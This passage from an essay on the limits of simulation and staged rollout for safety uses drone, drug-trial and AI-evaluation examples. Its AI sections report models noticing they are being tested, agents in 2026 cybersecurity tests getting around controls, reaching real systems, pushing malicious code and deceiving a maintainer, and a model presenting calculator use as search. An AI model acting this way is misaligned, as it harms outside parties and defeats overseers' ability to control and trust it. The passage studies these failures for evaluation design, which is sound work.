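| A separate copy of the model, asked to classify the record, calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning says that it is undergoing an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The written reasoning considers how the oversight or grading works | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, look for scheming and cheating. They had the highest rates on the last measure, at 62% to 76%, and are the tests in which a change in behaviour would matter most.

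The first measure shows only that the records contain clues. The copy of the model was given the whole record and a direct question, whereas the model taking the test had neither. The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also flagged some conversations with real users, mostly those who were testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

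The other two measures address the concern more directly, because they use the reasoning the model wrote during the test. They could still be too low, since a model might respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Also, not every mention of being tested changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues used automated judgements to check for such changes, and found that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated conversations based on real conversations.

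A developer could test for this effect by taking realistic cases, adding an obvious sign of a test to half of them, and comparing the results. A difference would show that the sign matters, but if there were no difference, some other sign that nobody thought to add might still matter.

Evidence from ordinary use avoids much of this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is a reasonable use of the record, although a few weeks of use provide little evidence about very rare events, and Anthropic did not have that record when it had to decide whether to release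 the model.

### Mistakes about the test's own boundary

Testers have a model of the sandbox too, and it can be wrong. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had acted on real systems: Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Incident Report*.

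| Tester | What the testers assumed | What was in fact so | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test had no internet access | A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations |
| OpenAI | Technical controls kept the agents off the internet | The agents were able to get around the controls | Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
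| AISI | Agents would use the internet to download the tools they needed | Some agents also used it for other purposes | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations |

Only Anthropic's connection was an accident. OpenAI had put up a barrier that failed, while AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to find out what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI misjudged what the agents would do with that access, but they did not break out of the sandbox that separated them from its other systems.

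The accident at Anthropic was hard to notice from the results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access, or about 1 in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 96% chance of finding none. A broader search later found another case, from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

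Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In its July account, it said they treated real systems as part of the exercise mainly because of this false belief. The reasoning of one model, Mythos 5, stated that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software it published ran on 15 real systems. An older model, Opus 4.7, continued even after its reasoning identified the target as real, while a newer research model stopped at that point.

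Anthropic has since revised its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, including motivated reasoning. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that this later assessment contradicts what the company said in July. Accurate instructions might have prevented the harm if the models had simply believed what their instructions said, but would help less if the models tended to reason their way to whatever conclusion let them carry on. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

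Part of the missing knowledge already existed within OpenAI, where a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5, and cybersecurity tests resumed after some repairs. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. The team's observation was an unknown known in Judge and Elahi's sense, much like the radio engineer's complaints about the mast.

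AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

These results do not establish that Mythos 5 does this in about a fifth of such tests, because the runs were not independent. Some agents left messages and materials online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete legitimately, though similar conduct occurred without that fault. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the tested versions were not the ones the public uses.

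AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. The Ariane engineers made a similar mistake by carrying over an assumption from a slower rocket.

These tests revealed conduct that the testers had not foreseen, and a completely sealed sandbox might have missed some of it. An agent can't try to deceive a software maintainer if the sandbox doesn't include one. But people outside the tests bore the risk without agreeing to it. A sealed test could include simulated maintainers, although that would bring back the problem of whether they behave like real ones. Either way, testers should check the sandbox's boundary separately, because the agent's score doesn't show whether the boundary is secure. Anthropic says that carefully checking every possible internet connection before the tests would have helped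 expose its mistake sooner.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's work on *deployment simulation* is probably the best case for realistic simulation, because it takes much of its setting from real use and then checks its predictions. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation between a user and an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for various kinds of misbehaviour. If 15 replies in 100,000 show a certain kind of misbehaviour, the researchers predict the same rate after release. Once the new model is in use, they grade its real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

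The users' messages contain things that no test designer would have thought to include, just as recordings of real flights could bring the mast's effects into a drone simulator. The replayed conversations also look real to a model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

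The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They made the predictions for the earlier models in retrospect.

The replays' predictions of the rate of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate changed by at least that much between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, the replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

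However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. They beat it on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This is a real advantage, because changes are what a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so the developer can't choose to trust the replays only in those cases.

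The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two parts:

predicted rate / real rate = (predicted rate / own-conversation rate) × (own-conversation rate / real rate).

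The left-hand part shows the effect of using an older model's conversations, and the right-hand part shows the effect of differences between the replay system and the real service. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system. If it had matched the service perfectly, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The two effects can also cancel. If old conversations doubled a rate and the replay system halved it, the prediction would be right, and nobody would notice either fault without checking them separately.

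Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replays can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replays would have found it before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers one fairly common behaviour that they looked for in retrospect. Even so, the behaviour came from the model, which is the real part of the test.

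Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they used have often changed since. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. When the simulating model had little information, a second model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers supplied the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some live services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

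It is impressive if a model can't tell simulated responses from real ones, but a convincing response can still be wrong, as can the generated streets in Waymo's world model. A simulated command to delete a file also deletes nothing that anyone needs. Testers who give an agent "read-only" access are assuming that it can't change anything, and they should check this before relying on it.

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million, and raising that chance to 95% would take a replay of about 30 million. The method also depends on the grader, which has to read the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. That reasoning may become less informative in future models.

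More replays would help with rare failures, but not with conversations that haven't happened yet. If a new model can book flights and the old one couldn't, the old conversations contain no bookings to go wrong. Each replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show a user following bad advice or coming back the next day with a stranger request. In early experiments, longer replays did not noticeably improve the predictions, but those predictions were about what the model writes, not what happens to people afterwards.

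Setting Reid and colleagues' safety factor requires comparisons like these. Most of OpenAI's predictions fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. But multiplying the calculator-hacking prediction by 5 gives 8.5 cases per 100,000, still far below the real rate of 35.2. To cover that case, OpenAI would have needed a factor of 21, which would make most of its other predictions much too pessimistic. Another company could not simply reuse these factors, because they describe the errors of one system for replaying ChatGPT conversations.

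The drone company has no earlier agent to learn from, but its human staff have been answering customers for years. It could remove names and addresses from those conversations and replay them with the new agent, which would test it on complaints that no engineer would have invented. But those customers thought they were writing to a person, and some may try for hours to persuade the agent to give them a refund once they know it is a machine.

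## Deciding what to allow after a clean simulation

After a million simulated deliveries without a crash, a drone company can report: "We found no crashes from wind, temperature, battery charge or positioning errors, in winds of up to 12 metres per second, on the routes we simulated." A reader can see that this doesn't cover radio signals, snow or people on the ground. Writing "the drone is safe" would hide those gaps, and a manager who read it would be less likely to ask about them before starting the service.

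Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a template for reporting a sandbox result. It states that the system had a given property across a given set of scenarios, and specifies the sandbox, the assumptions, the means of intervening, the way of measuring and the uncertainty. They add that such a result "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about real use.

### Six assumptions and a weakest link

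Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption that connect a sandbox result to a claim about the world.

| Assumption | What it concerns | The drone company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Which real processes the test represents | Wind and battery, but not radio signals |
| Coverage | Which scenarios, faults and rare events the test includes | No snow or darkness |
| Observability | What the testers measure | Real drones record their heading, but not the strength of the magnetic field |
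| Containment | What limits the harm if something goes wrong | Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but real ones could |
| Transfer | Why the result should hold outside the test | Real flights match the simulator, except on one street |
| Governance | Who can audit the evidence and how it feeds into the decision | The simulation team checked its own work |

In their view, a result misleads people when an assumption goes unstated and readers assume the most favourable one. This is common, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. The Ariane engineers had explicitly decided that three variables needed no protection, and nobody checked their reasoning against the new trajectory.

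To combine the evidence, Singh and colleagues grade it as absent, weak, moderate or strong on each quality that the claim needs. They use fifteen possible qualities, including fidelity, timing and reproducibility. The claim then receives the lowest of the relevant grades:

*E*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*).

Here *D* is the claim, *e*(*d*) is the grade for quality *d*, and the minimum is taken over every quality whose failure alone would invalidate the claim. A quality counts as absent if nobody has enough information to grade it. The overall grade rises only if the weakest quality improves.

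One of their examples is the claim that a driving program is ready for city streets because it has a high success rate in CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Quality of the evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over scenarios | Strong | Engineers can script the traffic and the weather |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Engineers can replay runs, but new software versions may change the results |
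| Fidelity | Moderate | The sensors and traffic are only partly realistic |
| Timing | Weak | The simulator doesn't run in real time, so it can't show missed deadlines |
| Transfer | Weak | Nobody has compared the results with real driving |

The evidence for readiness is therefore weak, and further successes in CARLA cannot strengthen it. The results do support the claim that the program handles the scenarios modelled in CARLA. Singh and colleagues also grade the evidence as strong for comparing a new version of the program with an old one in the same simulator. That grade seems too high by their own rule, because the comparison depends on reproducibility, which they grade as moderate.

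In their second example, researchers tested software for detecting cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant with real pumps, sensors and controllers. The evidence was strong on six qualities but weak for the claim that the software would protect a different plant, because the tests covered a fixed set of attacks on one plant. A more realistic copy of that plant would not have strengthened the evidence for that claim.

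In terms of probability, the weakest-link rule gives an upper bound, not the conservative lower bound that Singh and colleagues describe. If a claim needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%, but the rule would give 90%. The rule is best at showing which part of the evidence to improve next. For the drone company that part is transfer, and improving it means flying real drones.

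### Staged exposure

*Staged exposure* means introducing a system to the real world in steps, each small enough to limit the harm from a surprise. By the rule of three, the company's 3,000 clean real flights are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. A next stage of 30,000 flights could still result in about 30 crashes. In general, after *n* clean flights, a stage of *m* further flights could result in about 3*m*/*n* crashes.

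| Clean flights so far | Upper limit on the crash rate | Flights in the next stage | Crashes at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 330,000 | 30 |

If each stage is ten times as long as the whole record before it, the limit is 30 crashes every time, however good the record becomes. These are pessimistic limits, not forecasts, but the company has to be able to accept them. It can make the stages shorter or limit the harm each crash does.

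Suppose a drone that crashes in the town centre has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting somebody. Thirty crashes there would injure one or two people on average. Over empty farmland, where the chance might be 1 in 10,000, all 30 crashes together would have about a 0.3% chance of injuring anyone.

But farmland has no broadcasting mast and no tall towers, so 30,000 clean flights there would reveal little about the town. The company needs stages that keep the town's hazards but remove the people. It could fly past the mast at 5 a.m. on a Sunday with the street closed, or between the towers when the offices are empty. It should also avoid changing the route, the aircraft and the software at once, or it won't know which change caused a new problem.

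The company should also write stopping rules for each stage before that stage begins, because people who have just invested in 30,000 flights will find it easy to explain away the first odd result.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A drone crashes | It grounds every drone until somebody has explained the crash |
| Two drones turn the wrong way on the same street | It closes that street to drones and investigates |
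| 300 flights in a day produce 35 or more anomaly reports, when about 20 would be normal | It suspends flights and looks for a shared cause |

If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce 35 or more on about one day in 670, so the last rule would cause few false alarms.

If the true crash rate is 1 in 1,000, a rule that ends the stage at the first crash will stop it after about 1,000 flights on average, leaving the company with one crash instead of 30. The rule works only if the warning arrives before many more drones take off. The number of further flights exposed to a fault is roughly the number of flights per hour multiplied by the hours the fault takes to appear. At 20 flights an hour, if a fault takes three hours to appear, 60 more drones will have left before anybody knows about it.

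### TGN1412

In a 2006 drug trial in London, a whole group of volunteers received TGN1412 before the first warning sign appeared. The drug was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat rheumatoid arthritis and B-cell lymphoma, a cancer. It activated T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system, by attaching to a molecule on their surface called CD28.

Animal tests model what a drug will do in people. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys received 50 milligrams of the antibody per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks without ill effects. The researchers had chosen monkeys because the antibody attached to their CD28 about as well as to human CD28. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times smaller than the monkeys' weekly dose.

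On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in a drug trial at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reports that the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, with infusions ten minutes apart.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six developed severe headaches between 50 and 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had muscle pain in the lower back within 95 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

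At one infusion every ten minutes, a warning that takes 50 to 90 minutes to appear would come after five to nine more infusions, and only seven were left. Even if the first man reacted first, his headache began at 8:50, when three others had already received the drug and a fourth was about to.

The trial was planned in stages. Four groups of eight men would receive increasing doses, up to 5 milligrams per kilogram, with at least 14 days of observation before each increase. This protected the 18 men who would have received the higher doses, but not the six who received the drug in the first group.

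Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would have let the staff see his symptoms, and waiting until the next day would have left little doubt about the danger. But the wait is useful only if that man receives the drug, and the trial's random allocation gave him a 1 in 4 chance of getting the placebo. The Royal Statistical Society therefore suggests treating volunteers in pairs, one with the drug and one with the placebo, and leaving a "proper interval" between pairs. Treating six pairs a day apart would add five days to a stage that already included 14 days of observation.

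TeGenero had considered the danger that struck the volunteers, although the monkeys had given little sign of it. Other antibodies were known to make the immune system release large amounts of *cytokines*, signalling proteins that can cause severe inflammation. A letter to the ethics committee called this risk low but said that nobody could completely rule it out.

Four years later, *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression* (Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues, 2010) traced the probable reason to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys used for testing, so the drug could not activate them in the monkeys. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew about this difference in 2006. This explanation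 may be incomplete, though. *Living in LALA land* argues that scientists underestimated the part played by Fc receptors, which bind to the other end of the antibody.

Testing more monkeys of the same species would not have exposed the reaction, because they lacked the cell response it depended on. Dividing their dose by 500 did not prevent the reaction in people either, because a dose that is harmless to an animal without that response is a poor guide to what is harmless to a person who has it. The resulting dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, may have been close to the one with the greatest effect in people.

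A day's wait between volunteers would have protected most of the men, even if nobody understood effector memory cells. The unit monitored the volunteers but sent their blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the results were not available as the men became ill. A stopping rule that depended on those results would have taken effect too late.

Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that a government-appointed expert group under Gordon Duff recommended, among other changes, giving the first dose in similar trials to only one person and allowing enough time for reactions to develop before anyone else receives the drug. The group's final report kept the recommendation to give such drugs to people in sequence, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The Royal Statistical Society notes that a newspaper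 covering the disaster cited a textbook that already described the need for long enough intervals between volunteers.

### Where stages give little protection

Waiting a day is long enough to catch a reaction that takes an hour, but the harm from fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that Attarwala also describes, took months to appear. Animals had tolerated 100 times the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients, lasting two or four weeks, had shown no liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everybody, but seven more developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

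In this case the researchers did stop, but stopping could not undo the harm already under way. A stage has to last as long as a harm takes to appear, and for an unlisted harm nobody knows how long that is. If the drone company's 3,000 flights came from ten aircraft, each has flown about 300 times, so the record cannot show that a glued joint fails after 1,000 flights. The company could fly one drone ten times as often as the rest, so that failures from wear appear in it first. This would not reveal damage that comes with time rather than use, such as plastic becoming brittle after three summers in the sun.

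Other harms appear only at scale, as the swaying of the Millennium Bridge did. Ten drones in the air make 45 pairs that could collide, while 100 drones make 4,950, or 110 times as many. The company should have separate stages for increasing the number of drones in the air at once, because a million flights by one drone at a time would reveal nothing about collisions between drones.

Staging also relies on keeping most of the fleet away from whatever is new. If the company sends a software update to all 100 drones overnight, the whole fleet is back at the first stage, however good its record with the old software. The company can avoid this by updating one drone, then ten, then the rest. It can't expose the drones gradually to a solar storm that disturbs satellite positioning everywhere at once.

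When a harm is irreversible, even the first exposure may be too much. If a drone frightens a colony of rare seabirds away from its only nesting cliff, stopping flights after that incident doesn't bring the birds back. With the particle colliders that Ord and colleagues discuss, a disaster on the first run would kill everyone. In such cases, people have to find evidence without trying the activity, as they did with cosmic rays, or forgo the activity.

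### Safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

A safety margin can protect against many causes of failure without anyone having to list them. If every drone must land with at least 30% of its battery charge left, that reserve could cover an unexpected headwind, an ageing battery or a detour round a hot-air balloon, because all of these use up charge. The reserve doesn't protect a drone with a false heading, which can hit a wall even with a full battery.

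The value of a safety margin also depends on where engineers measure it from. TeGenero gave TGN1412 a 500-fold margin, but measured it from a dose that was harmless to monkeys. The Royal Statistical Society recommends laboratory tests on human cells when setting the first human dose of such drugs, because scaling a dose from another species may not be enough alone.

Independent barriers limit harm after something has gone wrong. A parachute that opens when its own sensor detects a fall works in much the same way whether the cause was a bird, ice or a software fault. It gives better protection if it doesn't rely on the flight computer or the main battery, since either might have caused the fall. Similarly, intensive care machines could support the TGN1412 volunteers' lungs and kidneys before the doctors knew how the drug had caused the damage.

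Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, point out that barrier failures are hard to detect in complex systems because they do not always cause an obvious problem straight away. Suppose each parachute has a 1% chance per month of developing a hidden fault. If nobody tests them, about 21% will be faulty after two years, and the company will find out only when drones fall. Monthly tests and repairs would keep the share at about 1% or less. Ale and Slater add that when a system has several layers of defence, the failure of one is unlikely to cause an accident, but repeated failures make it more likely that several layers will fail together.

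*Reversibility* means being able to go back. The company could keep its delivery vans for a year after the drones start, so that the town's pharmacy can still deliver medicines if the company grounds the fleet. It could also keep the previous version of the software ready to reinstall. Fallback options need testing too. For example, ordering all drones to return to the depot is unsafe if the way back passes the mast.

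Finally, the drones can check the model's assumptions as they fly. Some checks come from the inventory of what the simulator leaves out or holds fixed. For example, if nobody has simulated winds above 12 metres per second, a drone that measures 13 should land. A more general check compares the drone's behaviour with what the simulator predicts. If the compass shows the drone pointing north while its satellite positions show it travelling north-east in still air, the drone should land without using the compass. This check works even if the drone has no data about the mast that is disturbing its compass.

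General checks cause false alarms. If one flight in 500 triggers an unnecessary landing, a fleet that makes 300 flights a day will have about four such landings a week, and the staff will want to loosen the limit. Ale and Slater describe how deviations that cause no accident look less and less like warnings over time. People are also optimistic, and hard to persuade that something is dangerous when it has worked well so far. The company could require someone outside the delivery team to approve any looser limit.

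No check on the drone's path will detect the startled horse at the riding school, because the drone is exactly where the simulator predicted. A phone number painted on each drone, so that people can report such problems, might help more.

### Unlisted hazards on both sides

A clean simulation can never rule out hazards missing from its model. That alone doesn't justify grounding the drones forever, because the vans that would carry the parcels instead could also have hazards nobody has listed.

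The company can still compare the options. Vans have delivered parcels in the town for decades, so their accident record includes the effects of many hazards that nobody listed in advance. The drones' record covers only 3,000 flights. The company can also compare how bad a surprise could be under each option, how soon anybody would notice it, and whether the company could then stop deliveries.

Suppose vans seriously injure one person in every 2 million deliveries, and drones would replace them on 1 million deliveries a year. If the company spends a year on staged flights instead of launching at once, the drones would miss the chance to prevent at most half an injury on average. An immediate launch with a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause 1,000 crashes that year and, at one injury for every 20 crashes, 50 injuries. Drones would injure fewer people than vans only if their crash rate were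 below 1 in 100,000. To support that figure by the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 flights without a crash.

The same evidence could justify a different decision about another service. Suppose a hospital wants the drones to carry defibrillators to people whose hearts have stopped. It expects 1,000 flights a year to save ten lives. At a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, the flights would cause about one crash a year and one injury every 20 years. On those figures, the company should start the emergency flights now, with the parachutes and stopping rules in place, while it continues to test parcel deliveries in stages.
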